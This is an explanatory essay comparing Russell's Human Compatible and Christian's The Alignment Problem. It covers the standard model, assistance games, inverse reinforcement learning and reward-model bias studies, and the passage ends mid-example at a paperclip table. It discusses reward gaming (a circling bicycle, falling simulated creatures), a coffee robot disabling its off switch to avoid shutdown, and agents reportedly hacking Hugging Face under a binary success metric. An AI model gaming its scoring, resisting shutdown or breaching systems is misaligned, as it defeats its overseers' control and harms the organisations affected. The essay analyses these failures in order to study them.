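# Human Compatible and The Alignment Problem as Introductions to AI Alignment Research

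## The two books, their authors and their intended readers

*Human Compatible* and *The Alignment Problem* are books for general readers about AI alignment, the work of making artificial intelligence systems pursue what people intend or value. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *Human Compatible*, which Viking published on 8 October 2019. Brian Christian, an American author with two earlier bestsellers about computing, wrote *The Alignment Problem*, which W. W. Norton published on 6 October 2020. Both books came out before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and describe the field before it reorganised around large language models, the systems that generate text in such chatbots. Parts of them may therefore be out of date for someone reading them as an introduction in 2026.

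### Basic terms

A programmer spells out what ordinary software does, but sets up a machine learning system to learn its behaviour from examples. Most such systems today are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions made of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs and applies a non-linear rule to produce its output. Christian described how these networks are trained in *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2021) published for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. Each round of training compares the network's answer for a picture with the right one, then adjusts all of the network's internal multipliers so that its answer would have been a little closer. After enough rounds, the network can classify pictures it was not trained on. Christian estimated that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that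 set off the current wave, had some 60 million of these multipliers, and that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had about 175 billion.

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning problem. A system in some state takes an action, moves to a new state, and at certain points receives rewards, which are numbers. Nobody tells it which action was right. It has to find a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible over time, even when the reward comes long after the action that led to it.

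Designers have to write the reward function, the rule that assigns the numbers, and they can write it badly. Christian's favourite case is a group of Danish researchers in the 1990s who trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. Points for arrival alone would have given the program nothing to learn from until it got there by luck, so they added points for progress towards the goal but took none away for riding in the other direction. The program learned to ride in tight, fast circles, scoring on half of every lap. The fix is to reward the bicycle's position rather than its actions, so that a full circle earns a net total of zero. Russell worked in the 1990s on the theory of when designers can change a reward function without changing the best behaviour.

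Alignment starts from this gap between what designers reward and what they want. Christian told Wood (2024), in the Oxford alumni profile *Brian Christian*, that the problem is how to get machines to behave "in accordance with human norms and human values". Russell is warier of describing the problem this way. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he said that he did not want machines to have the same values as people, and that nobody could build in the right objective, partly because people do not fully know their own preferences. For example, he had never tried durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, so he did not know whether he would like it.

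### The field around 2016

Christian began full-time work on his book in the summer and autumn of 2016, when the people worried about AI formed two largely separate groups. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, warned that machines far more capable than people could escape human control. *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, described the harm that scoring algorithms were already doing. Christian thought of each book as a fire alarm for its own community, and wanted to write about what happened after the alarm.

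In the summer of 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors published the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Christian told Wiblin and Harris that the paper was important because it turned abstract worries into problems that machine learning researchers could start on at once, such as keeping a system reliable in conditions unlike those of its training. He also remembered how fast attitudes changed at NeurIPS, the field's main conference. People who said in 2016 that they worked on safety got puzzled looks, but a year later the conference had a full-day workshop on it. Even so, in 2021 Christian still spoke of only "several dozen people in the world" thinking about the subject, though he was probably speaking loosely.

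In August 2016 Russell and other academics founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at Berkeley, with a five-year grant of about $5.6 million recommended by the funder Open Philanthropy. In CHAI's *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) wrote that the center's objective was to reorient AI research "towards provably beneficial systems", that is, systems that could be proved to benefit people under stated assumptions.

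### Russell and *Human Compatible*

Russell came to the subject after writing the standard university textbook on AI with Peter Norvig. Its first edition, in the mid-1990s, had a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?", which he now calls a little equivocal because it said that people might lose control or might enter a golden age. The third edition, in 2010, gave more room to writers outside the AI profession who feared a loss of control. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that around 2013 it struck him that the whole field had set up its problem wrongly, and *Human Compatible* grew out of his first years of thinking about how to fix it. In the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2020, he and Norvig brought the alignment problem into the introductory material and discussed it in their own voice rather than as other people's opinion.

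*Human Compatible* has ten chapters in three parts. In chapters one to three, Russell traces the idea that to be intelligent is to achieve one's objectives, and shows how deeply several disciplines depend on it: economists maximise utility, control theorists minimise a cost function, and statisticians minimise an expected loss. Chapters four to six cover what goes wrong when engineers build very capable machines based on this idea, an approach he calls the standard model, and the usual arguments for not worrying. In chapters seven to ten, he proposes a different approach, in which the machine is uncertain what people want and learns about it from their behaviour.

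He acknowledged two problems that this would not settle. The first is that someone could use the same technology without the safeguards, which he compared to malware, where he thinks the world is "totally failing". The second is what he calls enfeeblement. He estimated that roughly a hundred billion people have lived and that each spent about ten years learning, so keeping civilisation going has taken a trillion person-years of teaching. If machines can run everything, the incentive to make that effort fades, and he had no answer to how a culture would keep it up.

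In the interview with Lucas Perry, Russell named two groups of intended readers. He wanted AI researchers to accept that the first phase of their field should end. He wanted the general public and people who follow policy to understand AI as a set of technologies with a common framework instead of "magic juice that triples the value of your startup company". Perry suggested that the book might also recruit economists, sociologists and moral philosophers to work on the problem. Russell agreed, because a machine that acts for many people at once raises questions that social scientists have studied for centuries.

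Russell also said he meant the book to differ from *Superintelligence* and from *Life 3.0*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, in two ways. He thought readers get more out of those books if they already know a good deal about AI, so he would teach them about it, and he would offer a solution to at least one of the ways AI could fail. Doing both in one book is difficult because a lay reader needs the first three chapters far more than a professional does, while the proposal in the last four is a technical research programme.

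### Christian and *The Alignment Problem*

Christian studied computer science and philosophy at Brown University and then took a master's degree in poetry. His earlier books were *The Most Human Human* (2011), about the Turing test, and *Algorithms to Live By* (2016), about everyday decisions, which he wrote with the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths. He told Polhemus, in *Brown CS Alum Brian Christian's Third Book Addresses Machine Learning* (2020), that *The Alignment Problem* took four years of research and about a hundred interviews with machine learning researchers. Christian reports on a movement, mostly through the people in it, whereas Russell argues for a position of his own.

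Christian's book also has three parts. "Prophecy" follows neural networks from the perceptron of the 1950s to AlexNet and describes systems that went wrong in use, including COMPAS, a program that American courts consulted to predict reoffending. "Agency" is about reinforcement learning and its long exchange of ideas with psychology. Christian recounts that spikes of the brain chemical dopamine in monkeys matched neither reward nor surprise, and that Peter Dayan, who had worked on the mathematics of reinforcement learning, recognised the pattern as a known algorithm in which the learner uses a later prediction to correct an earlier one. "Normativity" covers ways of getting human standards into machines, by imitation, by inferring people's goals from their behaviour, and by making the machine unsure of itself.

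Christian told 80,000 Hours that he opened with present-day harms as "an on-ramp" for people who had never thought seriously about safety in self-driving cars, "let alone AGI" (artificial general intelligence). This order also fits his thesis that fairness and long-term safety are one project. He made little effort to win over sceptics because he thought they would not read the book anyway, whereas Russell answers their arguments at length.

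Christian described the book's aim in several ways, with different readers in mind. He thinks of himself as an ambassador for computer science to the general public, and he offered a "crash course" in machine learning because he found that public discussion of AI lacked one. But computer scientists, who already knew much of the story, were among his most enthusiastic readers, and data scientists in ordinary companies took an interest as well. He also hoped the book would be "like a signal flare or a beacon" for undergraduates and even school pupils deciding what to do with their lives. In *The Human Implications of AI with Brian Christian* (Hamilton, 2024), he spoke of a "machine-learning 101" for judges, doctors and policymakers who suddenly have to work with these systems. Only his hope of reaching students was about drawing people into research, and he expressed it five months after publication,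 to an audience that 80,000 Hours advises on careers.

Christian delivered the manuscript of *The Alignment Problem* in October 2019, the month *Human Compatible* appeared. Copy-editing followed in January 2020 and typesetting in March, after which he could replace a passage only with one that fit the same space. The language models the book covers are therefore mostly word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, rather than the Transformer networks used by GPT-3 and its successors. He said in 2021 that if he were starting again, he would write more about Transformers.

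### Reviews and prizes

Ian Sample in *The Guardian* called *Human Compatible* "the most important book on AI this year", and it reached the longlist for the *Financial Times* and McKinsey business book award. James McConnachie of *The Times* was less sure that it was the popular book AI needed: "Its technical parts are too difficult, and its philosophical ones too easy." David Leslie in *Nature* and Melanie Mitchell in *The New York Times* rejected parts of the book's argument.

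*The Alignment Problem* was better received. *Kirkus Reviews* found it "technically rich but accessible", and in 2021 the columnist Ezra Klein called it the best book he had read on the main technical and moral questions of AI. It won a science communication award from the US National Academies in 2022, and *The New York Times* put it first among five books on AI in 2024. Christian (2020) also includes praise from Russell on the book's web page, but Russell was hardly a detached reader, since Christian lists himself as having become a CHAI affiliate in the year the book came out. Neither the award nor the ranking was for teaching future researchers, and the reviewers were mostly judging a work of popular science.

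### After ChatGPT

Penguin reissued *Human Compatible* in Britain on 28 September 2023 with an afterword. The announcement, CHAI's *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023), quotes McConnachie's closing words, "fascinating and significant", but omits his complaint and does not describe what Russell added. That year, Russell told CNN (2023) that large language models could bring general-purpose AI one step closer. In the testimony summarised in CHAI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he objected that nobody knows the internal principles on which such models operate, which causes severe problems for safety and regulation. The book centres on a different worry, about the objectives that people write down.

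Christian became an alignment researcher after writing The Alignment Problem. He told Wood that the book had left him with "a sense of unfinished business", and in 2023 he began a doctorate in experimental psychology at Oxford. AI researchers mostly assume that people choose rationally, and he likened this assumption to an IOU reading "insert actual model of human decision making here". He finished the doctorate in 2026 and is now a research fellow at CHAI.

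The papers of 2025 and 2026 on Christian's publication list range widely, from human care to the effect of AI assistance on people's persistence. Two of them, one from each year, concern reward models, which came to prominence after his book. To train a chatbot on human feedback, a developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt and asks people which they prefer. It then trains a second network, the reward model, to give every answer a score $r$ such that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B is

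$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either one, and when the gap is wide, the higher-scoring answer is almost certain to be preferred. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that score well. The reward model is a learned reward function, used because nobody could write one by hand.

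In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten publicly available reward models to score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every possible answer of one token (a word or piece of a word), about 128,000 or 256,000 answers depending on the model. The rankings differed widely between models that developers treat as interchangeable. Common words scored too high. Words for some groups of people, including Jews and Black people, scored very low, which the researchers think may be a side effect of training models to avoid harmful text.

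Two of the ten reward models came from the same developer and used the same preference data, but were built on different language models. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while the one built on Meta's Llama gave them to variants of "Freedom". In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference was due to chance. They put 54 versions of the question to the same ten models and used word lists that experts had coded for individual achievement and for relationships. Llama-based models ranked achievement words higher and Gemma-based models ranked relationship words higher, by about 0.4 of a standard deviation. The difference was already present in Llama and Gemma before any reward training, and it persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data.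 The evidence is limited to one-word answers from two model families, so it doesn't establish how much of this a user would notice in a long conversation. It does show that a score meant to represent people's preferences also depends on which language model the developer started from.

Christian told Hamilton in 2024 that training on human feedback had worked better than he would have imagined a couple of years earlier, though nobody knew how well it would work on more capable models. His publication list now includes a piece on how OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. In its title he proposes a "binary performance metric" as the cause, which would make it a problem with how success was measured, as with the Danish bicycle.

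## Russell's "standard model" of machines with fixed objectives

Russell starts his case in *Human Compatible* by arguing that most AI researchers consider a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. In this standard model, designers give the machine an objective and leave it to find the best way to achieve it. Russell wants to replace this definition with one that calls a machine beneficial to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve *people's* objectives.

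This small change of wording alters what a designer has to build. Because the objectives are now in people, the machine starts out uncertain about them and has to look for evidence of them in what people do. Russell spells out this idea in three design principles.

A machine that is uncertain about its objective can still act as if the objective were fixed. If it assigns equal probability to two possible objectives and can never learn more about them, it may as well pursue their average, which is itself a fixed objective. Russell (2022) therefore argues in *If We Succeed* that the main difference between the standard model and his own is that, in his, information about preferences flows from people to the machine while it runs. He treats the standard model as an extreme special case of his own, suitable only where people can write down everything they care about that the machine could affect.

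### The same assumption in other fields

Russell traced the definition back to Aristotle, who held that people take the end as given and deliberate about the means. In the seventeenth century, the theologian Antoine Arnauld accounted for uncertainty by proposing that people should maximise the value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the twentieth, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences obey certain consistency rules acts as if maximising a single quantity, utility. One rule is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Some early AI researchers tried to imitate human thinking instead, but the field settled on rational action.

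Reinforcement learning makes the assumption explicit. Designers supply a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The system then learns a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$. Nothing in the expression allows for $R$ being the wrong function. Russell finds the same structure elsewhere:

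| Field | What people supply | What the method looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A cost function and a goal | The cheapest sequence of actions that reaches the goal |
| Statistics | A loss function | The lowest expected loss |
| Control theory | A cost function, typically the deviation from some desired behaviour | The lowest cost |
| Economics | The utility of individuals, the welfare of groups or the profit of companies | Policies and mechanisms that maximise it |

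The Ideas Letter's *The Cult of Optimization* describes something similar outside AI. The word "optimization" was rarely used before 1950, then became much more common as engineers applied the method to rockets and aircraft and economists applied it to investment portfolios.

Russell's worry is about machines that act on their own answers, so it does not apply to every use of the same mathematics. An engineer who minimises a cost function to shape a wind turbine can look at the design before anyone builds it and discard it if the cost function was badly chosen.

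The assumption isn't quite universal in AI either. Russell told 80,000 Hours in 2020 that researchers in human-robot interaction, such as Dorsa Sadigh and Anca Dragan, had come to his way of working partly independently. A robot that shares a room with someone has to work out what that person is trying to do, if only to stay out of the way. Even an airline's website asks whether a customer prefers an aisle or a window seat, which would be unnecessary if the customer's objective were built in.

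### The argument in premises

Russell's argument against the standard model comes down to three premises:

1. An AI system optimises the objective that its designers give it.
2. Any objective that people can write for use in the real world omits something they value.
3. A more capable optimiser sacrifices what the objective omits whenever that helps, and it has reason to avoid being stopped.

If all three hold, such machines become more dangerous as they become more capable, and at some point people can no longer correct the mistake. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, gave a shorter version of this argument and credited the mathematician Norbert Wiener with stating the problem clearly in 1960.

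Russell's argument does not depend on machines becoming conscious or malevolent. He complained to 80,000 Hours that professional philosophers had read *Human Compatible*, talked to him for an hour or two and still reported that he feared spontaneous consciousness. He also chose not to base the book on an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines at an accelerating rate, because he did not want readers to conclude that everything would be fine if one never happened.

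### King Midas and what objectives omit

Russell claims that people cannot state their objectives completely. He calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. His food and his daughter turned to gold too. Stories about genies follow the same pattern, with the third wish always used to undo the first two.

Russell also gives a laboratory example, which is stronger evidence about engineering than a legend. He attributed it to the researcher Karl Sims. The aim was to evolve simulated creatures that could run, but the program scored each creature by the highest speed that its centre of mass reached. Evolution produced enormously tall trees that fell over, because the top of a falling tree moves very fast and no runner could match the score.

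Examples like this show that people often write bad objectives, but Russell's argument requires that they almost inevitably do, and for some tasks that plainly isn't true. The rules of Go define winning completely, so a program that wins has done everything asked of it. Russell accepts this. His claim is about machines that operate outside such artificial settings, where the number of things people care about has no obvious limit. He imagines a climate control system that is told to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level and does so by reducing the human population to zero. Adding "without killing anyone" would rule out that plan but still allow any other plan whose harms nobody thought to mention.

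A more practical objection is that designers can revise an objective once they see what it does. Russell described an online exchange about this with Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook. LeCun said that nobody would be so stupid as to put the wrong objective into a powerful machine. When Russell brought up Facebook's use of click-through, the rate at which people click on what they see, LeCun replied that the company had stopped using it because it was the wrong objective. By Russell's account, then, Facebook had made the kind of mistake that LeCun ruled out, but it had also noticed and changed the objective. Russell doubts that the new metrics changed the overall effect much. Revision works as long as people notice the damage in time, can repair it and remain able to change the machine.

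### Recommendation algorithms

Social media is Russell's main example of a wrong objective already doing harm. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, a 2019 magazine article based on a chapter of *Human Compatible*, he stated as fact that social media algorithms learn to optimise click-through by manipulating people's preferences, "with disastrous consequences for democratic systems". Speaking to 80,000 Hours the following year, he was more careful, calling his account of the mechanism "totally hypothetical" because he had not seen the code that Facebook or Google runs.

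To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose a user clicks on half of the ordinary articles in a feed. A provocative article has only a 30 per cent chance of a click, but seeing it makes the user click on 80 per cent of similar material from then on. An algorithm that maximises only the chance of the next click shows the ordinary article, since 0.5 is greater than 0.3. An algorithm that maximises clicks over ten rounds compares $10 \times 0.5 = 5$ with $0.3 + 9 \times 0.8 = 7.5$ and shows the provocative one. It needs no concept of politics or of a person. Russell therefore proposed that platforms should not use reinforcement learning to recommend content. He thought that supervised learning, which predicts what the user will click on, might narrow people's interests but would not deliberately shift them.

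The story is true of real platforms only if three assumptions built into the invented numbers hold. The company has to train its system on long-run rewards. People with extreme views have to be easier to predict than people with moderate ones, which is far from obvious. And the feed has to change people's opinions, though it may only follow opinions they already had or picked up elsewhere.

Russell suggested to 80,000 Hours that researchers try a recommender on different groups under controlled conditions and measure whether people's views became more extreme or whether they became more accepting of violence. Such an experiment can separate the effect of the feed from people's own choices over the period it covers, but finding no effect in a few weeks would not rule out a slower change over years. An audit that uses automated accounts can record whether a platform recommends more extreme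 videos over time, but it is weaker evidence that the feed changes people's views, because automated accounts have no views to change.

In 2020 Russell proposed this as a test for someone to run and had no result of his own. The claim that recommendation algorithms make users more extreme is therefore a hypothesis with a clear mechanism, not an established finding. The wider argument doesn't depend on it. The claim that companies put incomplete objectives into systems used by billions of people is much easier to defend than a claim about any particular effect on politics.

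### Gorillas, coffee and the off switch

Russell's gorilla problem is the question of whether people could keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. Gorillas survive only as long as people allow it. Nobody set out to harm them, but they have no say because people are better at getting what they want.

Russell acknowledges that the comparison has an obvious weakness, since gorillas did not design humans but people do design the machines. He replies that designing them helps only if someone has a good argument that the design will work, and that the standard model provides an argument that it won't.

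He also uses apes to respond to Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell says chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, yet people still have power over them. A machine could likewise be worse than people at some things and still outmanoeuvre them.

AI researchers most often respond that people could always switch the machine off. Russell answers with the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to prevent this because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a probability $p$ that someone switches it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is $1 - p$. If it can disable the switch, but doing so reduces its reward by $c$,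 its expected reward is $1 - c$. It does better by disabling the switch whenever $c$ is smaller than $p$. Staying on is a subgoal because it helps the robot deliver the coffee, even though no designer gave the robot a survival instinct. The same would be true of almost any other goal.

This argument is sound for a machine that plans well, knows it has a switch and can easily disable it. A coffee robot on sale today may meet none of these conditions. Russell's article compares switching off a superintelligent machine to beating AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by "just" putting stones on the right squares. The comparison holds only if the machine is already as good at planning in the world as AlphaGo is at Go. So the argument gives little reason to fear simple machines, but more as machines get better at planning. Russell's position depends on this, since he wants the field to change the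 design before machines plan well enough for the argument to apply.

### The common-sense objection

Two of the book's critics rejected the idea that a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would be foolish enough to kill everyone for the sake of the climate. One of them, David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, wrote in *Nature* that he struggled "to identify any intelligence" in a similar thought experiment, in which a machine asphyxiates humanity while removing acid from the oceans. The book also did not convince him that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive.

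The computer scientist Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, set out the objection more fully. Russell and Bostrom imagine a machine with all the flexibility of a human mind, the speed and precision of a computer, and no common sense. Mitchell doubted that a machine could have such flexibility without common sense. She argued that human intelligence is an integrated system, in which emotions, biases and social judgment may be part of what makes general intelligence possible. She thought any machine that acquired general intelligence would also acquire common sense and values, which would temper how it pursued its objectives, though she admitted that she could not prove this.

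Russell had already answered a version of the argument from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell agreed that the program might understand those problems perfectly well, but this would not change its plan if its objective gave them no weight. His answer relies on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom took from David Hume and which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which would not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because it became a better driver.

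Large language models make the distinction easier to see. A chatbot can explain at length why people would object to removing the human population to lower carbon dioxide. As Mitchell expected, common-sense knowledge has come with general ability. Whether this knowledge governs what a system does when it pursues a goal is a separate question, which Russell's reply to Brooks addresses.

But orthogonality is only a claim about what is possible. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Russell for 80,000 Hours, granted it and asked about the systems that people are likely to build. He suggested that AI developers might learn to improve systems' values along with their capabilities, as aircraft designers learned to make planes both safer and bigger. Russell first replied that every existing AI system can take an arbitrary objective; a game-playing program trained to lose will become extremely good at losing.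 This shows what developers could do but doesn't answer Wiblin's question about what they are likely to do. Russell also cited the track record of nuclear power, where engineers knew that their technology was dangerous and Chernobyl happened anyway.

That second reply is better, though it reduces a near-certainty to a risk. Mitchell gives a reason to hope that values come with intelligence, but Russell has reason not to count on it. A risk may be enough for his practical conclusion, since he wrote in *If We Succeed* that deploying machines with fixed objectives is irrational when there is "a significant possibility" that those objectives diverge from people's own.

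### Inner alignment and learning alone

Mitchell also objected to Russell's argument on the grounds that a generally intelligent machine's objectives will develop along with the rest of its intelligence and will not be easily "inserted". She found this reassuring, but some alignment researchers who share the premise find it alarming.

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at CHAI, reviewed *Human Compatible* in 2019 in his *Alignment Newsletter*, which he wrote for people already working on safety. He agreed with much of the book, including its change of goal from intelligent machines to beneficial ones. He mainly disagreed with the impression Russell gives that AI safety requires only the right objective, at least when one person deals with one machine. Shah expected other problems, and the first he named was inner alignment, where a trained system may acquire a goal different from the one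 it was trained on.

If developers train the coffee robot in buildings where the coffee machine always stands by the lift, a robot that heads for the coffee machine and one that heads for the lift earn the same reward. Training therefore does not select for one over the other. In a building with a different layout, the second robot competently goes to the wrong place, even though the reward function was correct throughout.

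A search program does not have this problem in the same way, because its designer writes the goal into the program, which checks each state against it. Russell told 80,000 Hours that two popular kinds of reinforcement learning agent hold no representation of their objective. The reward signal belongs to the training process, and the agent is "just an optimizer of that objective". He concluded that such an agent could never wonder whether its objective was the wrong one. If the agent does not contain the objective, there is also no guarantee that it will keep optimising it after training.

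So the premise that AI systems optimise the objective they are given looks safe for search programs but doubtful for trained ones. This adds a second way for the standard model to fail, since a machine can have the wrong goal either because people wrote the wrong objective or because training failed to instil the right one. But it also weakens Russell's diagnosis, which blames the failure on the objectives people put in.

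Shah connected this omission to Russell's view of how AI would progress. In the book, Russell says powerful AI requires several conceptual breakthroughs: understanding language and common sense, learning cumulatively, discovering hierarchies of action, and managing what to think about next. Shah could imagine powerful systems arising from learning alone, without these breakthroughs, and thought that OpenAI and DeepMind were implicitly betting on this. He thought inner alignment would clearly come up on their path, but suspected it would not on Russell's.

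Russell still held his view in 2022, when he called it overly optimistic to think that more data or more computing power would be enough. He described the language understanding of current systems as brittle and "often parrot-like". He also forecast a swing over the coming decade away from end-to-end deep learning, in which one network learns the whole task from raw data, and back towards modular systems built on logic and probability. He noted that his view was far from universally shared. The decade is not over, but large language models came from learning on a very large scale, and Shah's guess has held up better so far. The book's list of missing breakthroughs is a misleading guide to current research.

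### Whether a language model has a fixed objective

A large language model has at least two objectives during training, and both fit Russell's description. Developers first train it to predict the next word in a text, and then to score well with a reward model. Because the reward model learns from people's judgements, developers have in one respect moved towards the approach Russell recommends. He expected this because machines that learn what people want can make a lot of money. But once the reward model is built, developers use its score as a fixed objective for training the language model. This is still the standard model by Russell's test, which is whether information about preferences keeps coming in.

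King Midas chose the words of his wish, but the score can also be wrong in ways that developers did not choose, such as the biases that Christian and his colleagues traced to the underlying language models.

It is harder to say what objective the model has when someone is using it. Ordinary conversations aren't scored. The user supplies a task, and the model responds in ways that training made likely. But when developers run a model as an agent and grade the outcome, the model can score well without doing what they wanted. Christian explains the Hugging Face attack this way.

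A model that exploits its scoring may be pursuing the score itself, as Russell's argument predicts, or it may have kept habits from training that used to earn high scores, which would be closer to Shah's concern. A researcher could try to distinguish the two by changing how the scoring works and telling the model about the change. A model that pursues the score should adapt to the new rule, while one acting from habit should continue for a while with tricks that no longer earn high scores.

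A chatbot in use also differs from the machines in Russell's examples in a way that favours his alternative. It receives information about its users' preferences while it runs, because they tell it what they want, correct it and change their minds. One cannot tell from the conversation whether the chatbot treats a correction as evidence about what the person wants or only as more text to respond to.

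## Assistance games and learning what people want

Russell wants to replace the standard model with machines that treat corrections as evidence about what people want. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, bases them on three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At first, the machine does not know what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

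Russell uses "preferences" to mean how people rank possible future lives, as well as their tastes in products. He defines "behaviour" just as broadly, to include what people say and what they leave unsaid. In one of his examples, Harriet sends her robot, Robbie, to fetch coffee from a petrol station in the desert, but the station has none. A robot that took the order literally would go to a town two hundred miles away and return ten days later with the coffee dried up. But Harriet probably wouldn't have asked unless she thought there was coffee nearby at a reasonable price, so it makes more sense for Robbie to go back and tell her there isn't.

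In the 1980s, AI researchers stopped assuming that a machine knows the state of the world or the effects of its actions. But most of them still assumed that it knows its objective, as Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* points out. That assumption is odd for a program that recommends medical treatment, since patients, relatives, doctors and insurers care about different things, and nobody tells the program in advance how much they care about each.

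### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Russell's interest in learning preferences began in 1997, when he was talking to two colleagues who studied how fruit flies fly and cockroaches run. They hoped to train a simulated insect by reinforcement learning, but nobody knew what reward a real one was maximising. On a walk to the supermarket, Russell noticed that the slope and the uneven paving changed his gait, and realised that they had the problem backwards, because they already had the behaviour and needed to find the reward. He called this inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour.

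Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown preferences. A machine that uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, computes

$$P(\theta \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\text{behaviour} \mid \theta)\, P(\theta).$$

Here $P(\theta)$ is the prior, the machine's belief before it has seen anything, and $P(\text{behaviour} \mid \theta)$ is a model of how someone with preferences $\theta$ would act. Suppose an airline assigns Harriet a window seat and she accepts it without looking at the seat map. Someone who cared a lot about having an aisle seat would probably have looked, so Robbie lowers the probability that she does.

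The method has worked well in engineering. Russell's colleague Pieter Abbeel used it to teach model helicopters aerobatics. Copying an expert pilot's control movements fails because conditions are never quite the same twice. Abbeel's program inferred the path the pilot was trying to fly and flew it better than the pilot.

For an assistant, though, inverse reinforcement learning has two faults. The first is that a robot that watches Russell in the morning might come to want coffee itself, when it should only learn that he wants it. This is easy to fix by having the robot treat the preferences as Russell's. The second fault is harder to fix, because the method assumes people act as if nobody were watching. A surgeon with a student in the room explains what she is doing and points out mistakes to avoid, which would make no sense if she were operating alone. A robot would misread her unless its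 model of her behaviour included her reasons for teaching.

### The game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore made the person a player. They defined a game between a human $H$ and a robot $R$, which Russell later renamed an assistance game:

$$M = \langle \mathcal{S}, \{\mathcal{A}^H, \mathcal{A}^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

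- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states of the world.
- $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^R$ are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
- $\Theta$ is the set of possible preferences $\theta$, and $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward that both players receive.
- $P_0$ is the probability distribution from which the initial state and $\theta$ come. Both players know it, and it serves as the robot's prior.
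- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

At the start, the human learns $\theta$ and the robot doesn't. At every step, both see the state, choose their actions and observe each other's choice. They share the aim of maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right].$$

The robot always aims to maximise the human's reward, but it doesn't know the value of $\theta$. Because the human gets more reward from a well-informed robot, she has a reason to show it what she wants, and the robot has a reason to pay attention or ask. Nobody has to program teaching or asking separately. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) attributes the word "cooperative" in the game's original name to her incentive to act informatively.

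Games in which two players hold private information are extremely hard to solve, and general methods take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that this game is easier because $\theta$ is the only private information. In their reduction, an imaginary coordinator sees everything that both players see, but not $\theta$. The coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule that lists an action for each possible $\theta$. This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see the whole state. The POMDP has $|\mathcal{S}| \times |\Theta|$ hidden states, and the reduction also implies that the robot can play optimally while tracking only the current state and its belief about $\theta$.

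The coordinator still has many rules to choose from. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the number of choices at each step as $|\mathcal{A}^H|^{|\Theta|}\,|\mathcal{A}^R|$. With three actions for each player and ten possible values of $\theta$, this is 177,147. Later researchers reduced the computation exponentially, but according to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), planning this way is still too slow for a robot that has to respond while it works. The paper gives an exact solution for problems in which a single step can settle the robot's uncertainty.

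### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrated the game with office supplies, and *Human Compatible* retells the example. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ dollars to Harriet and a staple $1-\theta$ dollars. Robbie's prior is uniform, so he considers every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Harriet goes first and makes two staples, one of each or two paperclips. Robbie sees what she made, then makes 90 staples, 50 of each or 90 paperclips. Suppose he follows her lead:

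| Harriet makes | Robbie makes | Total value in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | $92(1-\theta)$ |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | $51$ |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | $92\theta$ |

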